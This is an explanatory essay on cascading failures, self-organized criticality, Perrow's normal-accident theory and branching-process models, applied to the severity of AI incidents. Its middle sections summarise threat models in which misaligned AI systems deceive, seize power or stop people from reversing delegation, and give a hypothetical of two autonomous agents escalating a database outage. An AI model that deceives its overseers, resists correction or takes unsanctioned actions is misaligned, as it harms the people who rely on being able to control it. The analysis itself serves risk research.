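# Cascading failures, self-organized criticality and the severity of AI incidents

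## What would it mean for an AI catastrophe to lie on the same tail as small failures?

A cascading failure is a sequence of failures in which earlier ones trigger later ones. When a power line trips, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, some of which may overload and trip too. The cascade may stop after two lines or black out a large region. Engineers study cascades in electricity grids, economists study them in financial markets, and physicists study them in simplified models such as sandpiles, where one added grain can set off a slide. In some of these models, cascades occur at every size, with no gap between small ones and catastrophic ones. Self-organized criticality is the tendency of certain slowly driven systems to reach a state where this happens without anyone tuning them.

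The idea that an AI catastrophe would lie on the same tail as small failures bears on a dispute about how such a catastrophe would happen. Some accounts describe an AI system, or several acting together, seizing power in a sudden planned move. Others describe a gradual loss of control, in which people hand one decision after another to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. Even if the gradual accounts are right, it doesn't clearly follow that AI accidents come in a continuous range of sizes, with today's mishaps and a future disaster on one curve. Explaining why requires a few statistical terms.

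### Two invented records

Suppose two insurers each have a list of 1,000 cases in which an AI agent (a program that acts by itself, for instance by sending payments or changing files) cost a client at least $10,000. The worst case on each list cost $10 million, but the lists differ in the losses between those two amounts.

| Loss of at least | Smooth record | Gapped record |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
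| $100,000 | 100 | 1 |
| $1 million | 10 | 1 |
| $10 million | 1 | 1 |

Severity means the size of an incident on one stated scale. The insurers use money lost, a grid operator would count customers cut off, and someone investigating a runaway swarm of agents might count the agents involved. An incident can be huge on one scale and tiny on another. Dividing each column of the table by 1,000 gives points on an exceedance curve, which shows the share of incidents at least as large as each size. At $100,000, that share is 10% for the smooth record and 0.1% for the gapped one.

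The smooth record follows a power law. Under a power law the density of incidents, meaning how thickly they lie around a given size x, is proportional to x to the power minus α, and α is the tail exponent. Adding up the density from x upwards gives the exceedance curve:

P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^−(α − 1)

Here x_min is the smallest size at which the law holds, in this case $10,000. The exceedance curve falls with exponent α − 1, one less than the density's. In the smooth record α is 2, so exceedance falls as 1/size. Of the 1,000 incidents above the minimum, about 100 exceed $100,000, 10 exceed $1 million and one exceeds $10 million. If α were 3, exceedance would fall as 1/size², so only about 10 of the 1,000 losses would exceed $100,000, and the expected number above $1 million would be 0.1. At α = 2, each tenfold band of sizes adds the same amount to total losses. The 900 or so losses between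 $10,000 and $100,000 cost about $23 million together, and so do the nine between $1 million and $10 million.

Every real power law has a cutoff, a size beyond which incidents become much rarer than the law predicts. A blackout, for example, cannot cut power to more customers than the grid has.

A gap is a range of severities with far fewer incidents than the sizes below and above it would suggest. It appears as a flat stretch on the exceedance curve, and in the gapped record the count stays at one from $100,000 to $10 million. The small losses in that record become about a thousand times rarer with each tenfold rise in size. If that trend continued, the expected number of $10 million losses would be one-millionth, yet the record contains one. An insurer who set premiums from the small losses alone would have left out about two-fifths of the total.

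An empty stretch below a single giant incident can occur by chance, though, so it does not prove a gap. In the smooth record, the law predicts an average of 0.9 incidents between $10 million and $100 million, so a list of that length has none there about four times in ten. The gapped record is convincing only because the smooth law predicts 99 incidents between $100,000 and $10 million.

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) sets out the standard method for real data. The first step is to choose a minimum size, since most records follow a power law only in their upper part, if at all. For each candidate minimum, one estimates the exponent α by maximum likelihood, which gives the value that makes the observed sizes most probable (for n incidents of sizes x_i above the minimum, α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min)), and then keeps the minimum whose fitted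 curve deviates least from the observed one. To test whether a power law is plausible, one generates many artificial records from the fitted law, refits each, and rejects the law if no more than a tenth of them deviate further from their own fits than the real record does from its fit. Finally, a likelihood ratio test compares the power law with alternatives, mainly the lognormal (in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve) and a power law with an exponential cutoff. The sign of the log ratio shows which form fits better, and a further calculation shows whether the difference could be due to chance. These tests are needed because judging the fit by eye is unreliable. When Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, all three exceedance curves looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes.

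### What the loss-of-control stories imply about sizes

A planned takeover is the easiest catastrophe to place, and it would probably lie off the tail of small failures. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a sociological critique of AI risk scenarios, names Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Joseph Carlsmith among those behind the conventional accounts in which AI systems rapidly seize control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which is about a different risk, summarises the usual fear as abrupt action by a misaligned system, one whose goals depart from what people intended, to gain a decisive strategic advantage, perhaps after a period of deception. The incident record would then contain many small losses from ordinary faults and one enormous loss from a plan. The frequency of the faults has no bearing on the plan, so there is no reason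 to expect the enormous loss to fall on the curve of the small ones. An AI that hides its aims might also avoid the incidents that would expose it. A gap between the small losses and the enormous one is likely but not certain, because takeover attempts could fail at any stage, and a half-successful one would be a middle-sized incident.

It is harder to tell whether gradual accounts of AI catastrophe place it on the same tail as small failures. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes failure in two parts. In the first, machine learning makes society better and better at getting what it can measure, and the things people care about but cannot measure slip away in what he calls a slow-rolling catastrophe. In the second, training produces systems that seek influence, and these spread because they perform well, until society could not recover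 if many of them failed together. Then a shock such as a war or a natural disaster causes a few automated systems to fail, their failures push others into conditions unlike those of their training, and the breakdown spreads. So an account that people cite as the model of gradual failure ends in an abrupt and very large correlated automation failure. Christiano also warns that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may see no medium-sized ones before the catastrophe.

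In the discussion under the post, the researcher Carl Shulman went further and argued that intermediate outcomes are unstable, because people who have fairly well-aligned AI will use it to repair the damage, and people who have lost the power to repair it will go on to lose nearly everything. This argument for a gap between small failures and catastrophe doesn't depend on an AI having a secret plan. Shulman allowed one exception, a patchwork world in which AI systems take over the United States and China while Japan keeps control of its own government. Measured by the number of people who have lost control of their government, that outcome would fall in the middle, though it would still be large.

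Earlier in the same exchange, Christiano had written that in the failures he thinks most likely, the videos people use to judge their AI systems would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, and an open robot takeover would follow perhaps about a year later. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, he described the same transition as a matter of delegation. Once people have handed the world's work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they have no other way to get it done, and the collective system could stop them from reversing the change. No particular accident marks this transition.

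*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes catastrophes that no single human or AI system brings about, and their speed is a poor guide to the sizes of the incidents in them. In the slow story, the "Production Web", companies adopt software that automates their managers. Heavily automated companies outcompete the rest, trade mainly with each other and flood the world with cheap goods. Nobody can bring a convincing case against them in court, because the legal test is harm to consumers and consumers are doing well. By the time people agree that these companies work against human survival, the facilities are too well defended to shut down, and land and drinking water run out. A log of lawsuits or insured losses would be nearly empty for most of that story. In the fast story, the "Flash War", two countries set up automatic systems that detect an attack and answer it with annihilation.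 One system malfunctions and everyone dies, with no possible outcome between that and no harm.

Kulveit and colleagues describe the most purely gradual case. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because these systems need human workers, soldiers and taxpayers. As AI replaces people in these roles, that need weakens, and people's loss of influence in one system speeds their loss in the others. This can happen without any AI intending it. Meanwhile, the economy may thrive by traditional metrics, and a state run by AI may have less crime and petty corruption. Because the result may be harms that people cannot easily recognise in advance, Kulveit and colleagues propose new measurements, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation. These measurements track levels that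 an observer could check on any given day, rather than incidents.

I think this is where the common inference breaks down.

"Gradual" describes how one quantity changes over time, while a smooth tail describes how the sizes of many separate events are distributed. A reservoir can empty gradually without ever causing a flood. If human influence declined in the same way, the incident record could look mild, or even improve, right up to the end, and the exceedance curve would show no trace of the decline.

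A catastrophe that builds up from small incidents may still not lie on the same tail as they do. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts an "accumulative" hypothesis with the "decisive" one, for which she quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's view that a true existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms such as manipulation, security breaches and economic disruption add up and weaken society's resilience until they pass critical thresholds. These small harms may well come in a smooth range of sizes. But beyond a threshold, the damage is out of proportion to the harm that triggered it, and the collapse could be far larger than any earlier incident in the record.

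Jedlička objects that every feedback in the scenarios of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues reinforces the risk. Real societies resist, and if workers, voters and governments fight over AI, the path may branch, reverse or jump. Some of those fights would themselves be middle-sized incidents and would fill in the middle of the severity curve, while others might stop the process before any catastrophe. This is a plausibility argument from the history of technology and gives no estimate of incident sizes, but it shows how much the expected record depends on the assumption that nobody pushes back.

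An AI catastrophe could happen suddenly and still lie on the same tail as smaller failures. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) analyses systems in which a controlling quantity fluctuates at random near a point where behaviour changes suddenly. Under certain conditions, the probability of a sudden large transition closely matches the tail probability of a heavy-tailed damage distribution, in which extreme losses are far more common than under a bell curve. The result is mathematical and does not establish whether actual AI systems meet those conditions.

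### Three claims in one word

People who call the severity of AI incidents continuous may mean that there is no gap in size between small and large incidents, that small incidents warn of large ones, or that the rate of large incidents can be calculated from data on small ones. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

Losses can have no gap in their sizes and still occur in random order. Suppose each loss in the smooth record is an independent draw from the same power law. The list then has no gap, but the $10 million loss is as likely to come after a quiet month as after a bad one, so someone reading the entries in order would have no warning of it.

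A small incident is a useful warning if it comes about in the same way as a large one, because people who investigate it then learn how the large one would happen. This can be true even if no incidents of intermediate severity occur. In the version of the Flash War in which humans watch the detectors, suppose an officer recognises a false alarm and does nothing. The incident has zero severity on any scale of deaths or money, but investigators could learn nearly the whole route to extinction from it. By contrast, a thousand chatbots that misquote refund policies may produce a smooth curve of small losses without teaching anyone anything about how automated companies slip out of human control.

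Extrapolation requires the strongest assumptions. The same law must hold from small sizes to large ones, with no cutoff or change of slope in between, and the rate must stay constant while AI systems change. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, suggests that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses from a single incident appear to be rising. A curve fitted to the losses of 2022 would then be wrong for both small and large losses. The choice of curve also matters. Clauset and colleagues warn that curves that look identical within the data can diverge enormously beyond it. For the power law and the lognormal in their example of similar-looking samples, the share of incidents beyond a thousand times the minimum differs by a factor of about two, and the share beyond a million times the minimum differs by a factor of several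 hundred thousand.

The most severe catastrophes may also follow more than one statistical law. Wei Dai, another commenter under Christiano's post, objected that AI risk has too many separate routes for any one story to capture most of it, and mentioned AI-powered propaganda that drives people mad and economies that merge under a single AI. Each route would have its own rate, and only some would produce small incidents of the same kind.

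An AI catastrophe would lie on the same tail as small failures if a single process produced losses of every size and the cases differed only in where it stopped. Showing that a catastrophe could develop gradually is not enough. Cascades are the obvious candidate for such a process, because one failure triggers the next both in an outage that ends after two power lines and in one that takes down the grid. Whether this holds for AI systems depends on how closely people connect them and on whether anyone can step in between one failure and the next.

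## Why do tightly coupled systems fail in ways nobody foresaw?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated in 1999) that some systems will eventually have accidents nobody could have foreseen, however careful their operators are, because of the way their parts connect. Half of his theory concerns whether anyone can step in between one failure and the next. He based the theory on the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979.

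### Three Mile Island step by step

The plant had two water loops. Pressurised water in one loop carried heat from the reactor core to the other, where water turned to steam and drove a turbine. Around 4 a.m. the pumps feeding the steam loop stopped, probably because water had leaked into the air lines that worked some of its valves. The turbine shut down automatically. The reactor loop heated up, its pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let off steam, as designed. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor also shut down automatically.

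A reactor that has just shut down still gives off about 6% of its normal heat, so it needs cooling. Emergency pumps started up to feed the steam loop, but two closed valves blocked their water. Workers had closed the valves for a test two days earlier and may never have reopened them. Two control-room lights showed that the valves were closed, but a maintenance tag covered one and the operators missed the other. They found the closed valves after eight minutes. The delay did little physical harm, but it distracted the operators from a worse problem.

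At Three Mile Island, a relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped from the reactor loop for more than two hours. The control room had an indicator light for this valve, but the President's Commission on the accident found that the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent.

The operators also had no gauge for the water level around the core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the vessel was always full in normal running, so a gauge had seemed unnecessary. They relied instead on the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor loop. That level kept rising, soon because steam bubbles in the reactor were pushing water up into the tank. The operators had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, so when two emergency pumps began pouring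 water into the reactor loop, they shut one off and cut the other back to a trickle. Later the main coolant pumps began to shake because steam was passing through them, and the operators switched those off as well. The core overheated, and nobody closed the backup valve behind the leak until 6:22 a.m.

Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on his theory. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but that "operator error" did not explain the fundamental causes. The operators did what they had learned to do, relying on instruments that misled them.

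### Complexity and coupling

One of the two dimensions of Perrow's theory is interactive complexity, the capacity of parts to affect each other in sequences that operators neither planned nor can easily see. His examples include the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a submerged wreck in the Mississippi. The wreck cut the hull where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room and then past a shaft into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. Nobody had designed a connection between the oil tank and the engine room; they were only close together. Other sources of complexity include feedback loops, indirect information and parts that serve several functions at once. Perrow calls a system linear if nearly all its interactions follow an expected order.

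A tightly coupled system lacks slack, so a fault in one part reaches others before anyone can intervene. Its steps cannot be delayed or reordered, and there is only one way to reach the goal. Any buffers must be built in beforehand, because there is little chance to improvise them. A university is more loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision the next term.

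| | Linear | Interactively complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Tightly coupled** | dams, continuous processing of drugs or bread | nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loosely coupled** | most manufacturing, the post office | universities, welfare agencies |

Perrow expects what he calls system accidents in the top right cell, where systems are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that small failures can combine in ways that baffle the operators, and tight coupling means that the trouble spreads before they can work out what is happening. A dam can also fail catastrophically, but people can see what is happening when it does. Complexity and coupling are matters of degree, and even a nuclear plant consists mostly of linear interactions.

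Managers of systems in that cell also face a dilemma. Tight coupling favours central control, because responses must be fast and only the top of the organization sees the whole system. Complexity favours leaving decisions to the people on the spot, because only they can make sense of an unusual combination of small faults. Perrow doubts that an organization can do both at once.

### What "normal" means

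Perrow calls these accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they happen often. Dying is normal for people, he notes, although each person does it only once. A system accident may be very rare and still be certain to happen if the system runs long enough. He concludes that people should abandon, shrink or completely redesign the systems with the greatest potential for catastrophe.

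Perrow also thought that extra safety devices could make matters worse, since a backup is one more part that can fail, interact with others or mislead an operator. He quotes E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who blamed added complexity for failures that disable several components together and observed that every proposed fix added more components. According to the publisher's summary of Perrow's book, tests of a new safety system helped to produce the meltdown at Chernobyl. Backups can still be useful, but their benefit depends on whether they are really separate from whatever they protect.

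Perrow's theory doesn't predict how accident sizes are distributed, so it cannot yield a power law. Perrow attributes the rarity of catastrophes more to an accident's surroundings than to the system itself. In 1984 a gas leak from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The US government later counted 17 releases in 20 years in the United States with the same catastrophic potential. None caused a disaster on that scale, because a catastrophe also requires unfavorable wind, a nearby population and no warning.

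This account could produce different severity curves. If severity is the product of many independent factors, such as the amount of gas and the number of people at home, its logarithm is a sum of many independent terms, which tends towards a bell curve, so severity would be roughly lognormal. If one missing condition is enough to bring the harm close to zero, the record would contain many harmless releases, a few disasters and perhaps a gap between them. Perrow gives no numbers for deciding between these possibilities.

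### The critics and their evidence

Some organizations run hazardous, tightly coupled systems with remarkably few serious accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied flight operations on US aircraft carriers, where young crews with fast turnover land jets on a moving deck. They found that carriers performed far better than expected from the prevailing view that most organizations of this kind will fail spectacularly at some point. The wider research programme also covered air traffic control and a Californian power company that ran a nuclear plant, according to Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, which summarizes a 1991 paper by La Porte and Paula Consolini.

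These researchers credited constant training, overlapping supervision and informal networks that form when work speeds up. The idea of an organization that keeps redesigning itself in this way goes back to the organizational theorist Karl Weick. A later list of traits includes preoccupation with failure and deference to expertise, and the Academy of Management's *Want to Improve Hospitals? Study Aircraft Carriers' Crews* repeats it. Deference to expertise partly resolves Perrow's dilemma, since authority can move to whoever understands the problem and then return.

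There are good replies to this. Perrow argues that air traffic control became safer partly because separation rules and narrow routes loosened its coupling. If so, it had moved away from the dangerous cell of his chart. The studies mostly covered subunits, such as flight operations, and *Organizing for Reliability* acknowledges that these may not represent the whole organization. A clean record is also weak evidence about rare events, since an organization averaging one catastrophe per century would still have about a 60% chance of avoiding one in any given 50 years.

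Scott Sagan tested both theories on accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to Perrow, who is not a neutral source, Sagan found the high-reliability theory inadequate. Sagan also argued that organizations fail to learn because the groups inside them protect their own interests, which made training ineffective and often led people to draw the wrong lessons from accidents. The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Perrow says that system accidents are inevitable but rare, and the high-reliability researchers say that good practice can make them rarer. The claim that system accidents are inevitable is hard to test, because no finite period of safe operation could refute it.

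Many of the worst disasters had ordinary causes, which is a bigger problem for Perrow's theory. He concedes that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were not true system accidents, because people made large and avoidable mistakes in all of them. He puts such accidents down to production pressure, investigations that blame the operators, and companies that can pass the costs on to the public. The Three Mile Island accident, on which he built his theory, melted a very large amount of fuel but caused few if any deaths. It exposed the two million people around the plant to an average extra dose of about one millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

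Perrow's definitions are also loose. He lists the features of complex and tightly coupled systems but offers no way to measure them, so an analyst who already knows about an accident can easily find complexity in its history. The line between an interaction and a broken part is uncertain too. *Perrow's `System Accidents'*, a discussion of an aviation example, points out that the interface between two parts can itself count as a part. An unforeseen interaction can then be classified as the ordinary failure of a component that had not been listed.

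### Safe agents, unsafe systems

Groups of AI agents share several of the features on Perrow's list. Their developers understand them only partly, the agents work from indirect information, and they often run on the same underlying model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) identifies six ways in which groups of language-model agents inside a single organization fail. Its central point is that checking each agent separately cannot establish that the group is safe.

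In one of their invented cases, an agent that manages an electricity grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but still fragile. An agent that writes public announcements takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. Demand surges and the substation fails again. The accident results from the combination of two reasonable outputs rather than a malfunction in either agent, which is close to what Perrow had in mind.

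In their example of a cascading reliability failure, by contrast, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books trucks. The company has committed millions before its managers notice. The sequence is linear in Perrow's sense because each agent receives its input in the planned order. One ordinary mistake spreads because nobody checks it along the way. More slack would help even if no one understood the agents any better.

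Adding agents as a check may help less than it appears to. Suppose five fraud detectors each miss one fraud in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss the same fraud once in 100,000 cases. If they all run on the same model and miss exactly the same frauds, all five will miss one fraud in ten. Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse. It is a common-cause failure, in which parts fail together because they share a flaw, without one triggering the next.

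*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, sorts 17 risks into seven categories. It puts more weight on consequences for society as a whole than *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), which it identifies as the closest earlier work. One of its risks is "strong coupling", but it uses the term for agents so similar and so trusting that they copy each other's errors. Perrow's coupling is about time and slack, and a group of agents could have either property without the other. Another risk is that individually safe agents form an unsafe system. The study cites the computer scientist John Rushby, who distinguished unexpected interactions between components from unexpected behaviour along a known connection. The substation is an example of the first, and the misread chart is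 an example of the second.

Both studies identify routes that a failure could take, much as Perrow did, but neither estimates how large the failure would be. Reid and colleagues leave severity out because it depends on the deployment, and Darius and colleagues work from scenarios and the existing literature.

### Agents on call

Software companies keep engineers on call to respond when something breaks at night. Boris Tane, the founder of a company in this business, has proposed making AI agents the first responders and giving them a tool for paging a human when they get stuck. Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, discusses the proposal in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He expects it to work in many cases, but worries about cases where the agents try a repair, make the fault worse, and only then page a human.

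Suppose an online shop's database accepts 500 connections at once, and its 20 web servers open 20 connections each, 400 in total. One agent manages the web servers and another manages the database, and both can act without permission. At 3:00 a.m. a scheduled sales report slows the database, so pages load slowly. The web agent treats this as a surge in visitors and starts 20 more servers. These try to open another 400 connections, and the database refuses 300 of them. The database agent concludes that the database is failing and switches to a standby copy. The standby has not yet loaded any data into memory, so it is even slower, and the web agent adds more servers.

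At 3:15 one of the agents pages an engineer. She finds an overloaded standby, more than twice the usual number of servers and two agents still making changes. The sales report stopped when the database agent made the switch, so the original cause is no longer visible. The damage depends on how many rounds the agents complete before she stops them, and estimating the odds of each number of rounds requires a mathematical model of cascades.

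Much of this shop has slack. The report could have run an hour later, customers' orders could wait in a queue, the engineer can shut down the extra servers in minutes, and the shop could close until morning without disaster. But there is no slack between the two agents, because each responds within seconds to what the other has done, while a person needs several minutes to wake up and work out what is going on. Actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting records to free up space, also leave no slack.

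The company could loosen the coupling by capping the number of servers an agent may start in an hour, or by allowing only one agent to make changes at a time. But as Perrow warned, safety devices can cause failures of their own. If the web agent holds the right to make changes while it waits for its new servers to help, the database agent cannot stop the report. A fixed cap can fail in fewer ways than a third agent that supervises the other two, especially if all three run on the same model.

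## How can one chain of failures end at any size?

The usual mathematical model of a cascade is the branching process. One failure triggers a random number of others, each of those triggers a random number more, and the cascade ends when the latest failures trigger nothing. *Critical and Near-Critical Branching Processes* dates the model to 1874, when it was used to explain why family names disappeared among the British peerage. In the same way, a surname disappears when nobody in a generation passes it on.

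### One failure and those that follow

Suppose one failure triggers two others, one of those triggers a fourth, and then nothing more happens. The size of this cascade, S, is 4, because the count includes the first failure. The branching ratio λ is the average number of further failures that one failure directly triggers. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004), in *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure*, work through the model in stages. One failure starts the cascade, the next stage has λ failures on average, the one after that has λ², and so on. If λ is below one, these averages add up to a finite total:

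1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

At λ = 0.5 the average cascade has two failures, and at λ = 0.9 it has ten.

To find the chance of each size, one also needs to know how the number of triggered failures varies. If each failure has a small and equal chance of triggering each of a great many other parts, that number approximately follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly m further failures is e^(−λ)λ^m/m!. At λ = 0.9 a failure triggers nothing about 41% of the time and exactly one other about 37% of the time. The total size then follows the Borel distribution, which takes its name from the French mathematician Émile Borel:

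P(S = s) = e^(−λs) (λs)^(s−1) / s!

The formula combines two requirements. Every failure in a cascade except the first is triggered by another, so the s failures in a cascade must together trigger exactly s − 1. They trigger λs on average, so the Poisson probability of exactly s − 1 is e^(−λs)(λs)^(s−1)/(s−1)!.

The cascade must also not stop early. If three failures trigger one, one and zero others, in that order, the cascade stops after the third. In the order one, zero, one, it would stop after the second, and in the order zero, one, one, it would stop after the first. For any list of s numbers that adds up to s − 1, exactly one of the s rotations keeps the cascade going to the end. This divides the chance by s and turns (s−1)! into s!.

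This argument does not depend on what the failures are. *Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community* (2018) derives the Borel law for disease outbreaks that die out early, *Analysis of the impact degree distribution in metabolic networks* (2011) uses it for disruptions in the chemical networks of cells, and *Susceptibility in subcritical random graphs* (2008) shows that it describes the sizes of connected clusters in a large random network.

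### Why the power law appears only at λ = 1

For large sizes the Borel law takes a simpler form, which Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, give for a slightly more general model:

P(S = s) ∝ s^(−3/2) e^(−s/s_c), with s_c = 1/(λ − 1 − ln λ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. When s is far below s_c, the exponential factor is close to one and sizes follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5. Beyond s_c, the exponential factor shrinks quickly and makes larger cascades very rare, so s_c is the cutoff. At λ = 1, the expression λ − 1 − ln λ equals zero, so there is no cutoff and the power law continues indefinitely.

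At λ = 1, s failures trigger s others on average. A cascade of size s contains s − 1 triggered failures, because the first was not triggered by another, and this is close to the average. The actual number typically differs from the average by about √s, so the chance of getting exactly s − 1 falls only as 1/√s. The cascade must also not end before it reaches size s, which divides the chance by s. The probability of a cascade of size s therefore falls as s^(−3/2).

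At λ = 0.9, by contrast, 1,000 failures trigger 900 others on average, with a standard deviation of 30. A cascade of 1,000 requires them to trigger 999, more than three standard deviations above the average. For a cascade of 10,000, the required number is more than ten standard deviations above the average. The gap between the required number and the average grows in proportion to the cascade size s, while the standard deviation grows only as √s, so the chance of a cascade of size s falls exponentially as s increases.

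| λ | Average size | Cutoff s_c | Cascades that stop at the first failure | Chance of at least 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | about 5 | 61% | effectively zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 190 | 41% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 20,000 | 37% | 1.7% |
| 1 | infinite | none | 37% | 2.5% |

Near the critical point, the cutoff is roughly 2/(1 − λ)², so halving the gap between λ and 1 doubles the average size but quadruples the cutoff.

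It is hard to tell from small cascades how close a system is to the critical point. As λ rises from 0.9 to 1, the share of cascades that stop at the first failure falls only from 41% to 37%, while the chance of at least 1,000 failures rises about 2,500-fold. Even at λ = 1, about half of all cascades end after one or two failures, so an engineer with a short record could easily mistake the system for a safe one.

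At λ = 1 the exceedance curve is close to 0.8/√s, so a cascade has to be 100 times as large to be ten times as rare. *How many outbreaks before an epidemic?* (Rapallo, Scalas and Terna, 2025) simulates outbreaks in which each infected person is equally likely to infect any other person. In a population of 10,000, with one person infected at the start and each case infecting one other on average, a tenth of outbreaks reached about 61 cases or more, close to the 64 that the formula gives. In a population of 1,000 the figure was only 49, because even moderately large outbreaks began to run short of people to infect.

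A tail exponent of 1.5 means a heavier tail than the exponent of 2 in the smooth insurance record. If losses are proportional to the number of failures, each tenfold band of sizes in a critical system adds about three times as much to total losses as the band below it, whereas with an exponent of 2 each band would add the same amount. Large cascades therefore account for most of the damage, even though they are rare.

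The exponent also doesn't depend on the Poisson assumption. Dobson and his co-authors rely on a theorem, published by R. Otter in 1949, that gives an exponent of 1.5 at λ = 1 for a very wide class of rules about how many further failures each failure triggers. Because the value of λ matters far more than the details of the triggering, a power law in real records needs some explanation of why the system would be at λ = 1, such as self-organized criticality.

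In the model, halving the number of first failures halves the number of cascades of every size. Reducing λ from 1 to 0.9 leaves the number of cascades unchanged but removes nearly all the largest. Dobson and colleagues propose that engineers keep λ in power grids under a set limit below one, in addition to the usual efforts to prevent the first few failures. The drawback is that lines must carry less power than they could.

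### Above the critical point

When λ is above one, a cascade may still die out, since the first failure may trigger nothing. Call the chance that it instead takes off, and would grow forever in an unlimited system, p. A cascade dies out only if every chain that the first failure starts also dies out, and each of those chains has the same chance 1 − p of doing so. For Poisson triggering this gives

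p = 1 − e^(−λp)

When λ is 1 or below, the only solution is p = 0. Above that, p is about 18% at λ = 1.1, 58% at λ = 1.5 and 80% at λ = 2.

Every real system is finite, so the growth has to stop. In an epidemic it stops because people who have recovered are immune. Britton (2009), in *Stochastic epidemic models*, shows that if z is the share of a large population that a major outbreak infects, then 1 − z = e^(−λz), which is the same equation as the one for p. A person escapes only if none of the infected people infect them, and the chance of that depends on how many people are infected. At λ = 1.5, a major outbreak infects about 58% of the population.

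Britton simulated 10,000 epidemics at λ = 1.5 in a population of 1,000, each starting with one infected person. About 68% stayed small. Nearly all the rest infected between 480 and 680 people, close to the predicted average of 583, with a clear gap between the two groups. About a third became large, instead of 58%, because infectious periods in his simulation varied in length. Some people infected many others and more people infected nobody, so an epidemic was more likely to die out early. The size of the major outbreaks depended only on the average number of people each case infected.

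With Poisson triggering, the cascades that die out at λ = 1.5 have the same size distribution as cascades in a subcritical system with λ of about 0.63. They average fewer than three failures, with a cutoff of about 11. In a system of 1,000 parts, most cascades involve either fewer than a few dozen failures or around 580, and almost none fall in between. This leaves a gap in the severity curve, even though small and large cascades start the same way and follow the same rule. The first few steps, which are largely a matter of luck, determine whether a cascade stays small or becomes large.

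The gap between small and large cascades is much less clear when λ is barely above one. At λ = 1.1 in a population of 1,000, the large cascades centre on about 176 cases with a typical spread of about 130, and the small ones have a cutoff of about 210, so the two groups overlap. In a population of 10,000, the large cascades centre on about 1,760 cases with a spread of about 400, far above the same cutoff. In the small populations they studied, Rapallo and colleagues found two peaks in cascade size at λ = 1.5 and 2.5 but only one at λ = 1.1. In populations with 16 to 45 people at risk, the second peak first appeared at a λ of about 1.15 to 1.17, and they expect this threshold to approach one as populations grow.

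### When survivors carry the load

Unlike epidemics, which slow down as they spread, failures in a power grid can speed up, because each tripped line adds to the load on the rest. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2005) built the CASCADE model to capture this in *A loading-dependent model of probabilistic cascading failure*. The model has 1,000 identical parts, each starting with a random load drawn uniformly between a minimum and 1. A disturbance adds 0.0004 to every load. Any part whose load now exceeds 1 fails, and each failure adds another 0.0004 to the load on every other part. This repeats until a round produces no new failures.

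The branching ratio, λ, depends on how closely the loads are bunched. With an average load of 0.8, the loads run from 0.6 to 1. The chance that a particular part is within 0.0004 of its limit is 0.0004/0.4, or one in 1,000, so each failure pushes about one of the 1,000 parts over its limit, and λ is 1. With an average load of 0.6, the loads run from 0.2 to 1 and λ is 0.5. Raising the average load from 0.8 to 0.9 narrows the range to between 0.8 and 1 and doubles λ to 2.

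The three regimes appear as the load rises. At a load of 0.6, large cascades are exponentially rare. At 0.8, Dobson and his co-authors found a stretch of power law with an exponent of about 1.4, close to the value for a branching process. At 0.9, the cascade either stays small or takes down all 1,000 parts. The second outcome happens 80% of the time, which matches the chance that a cascade takes off at λ = 2.

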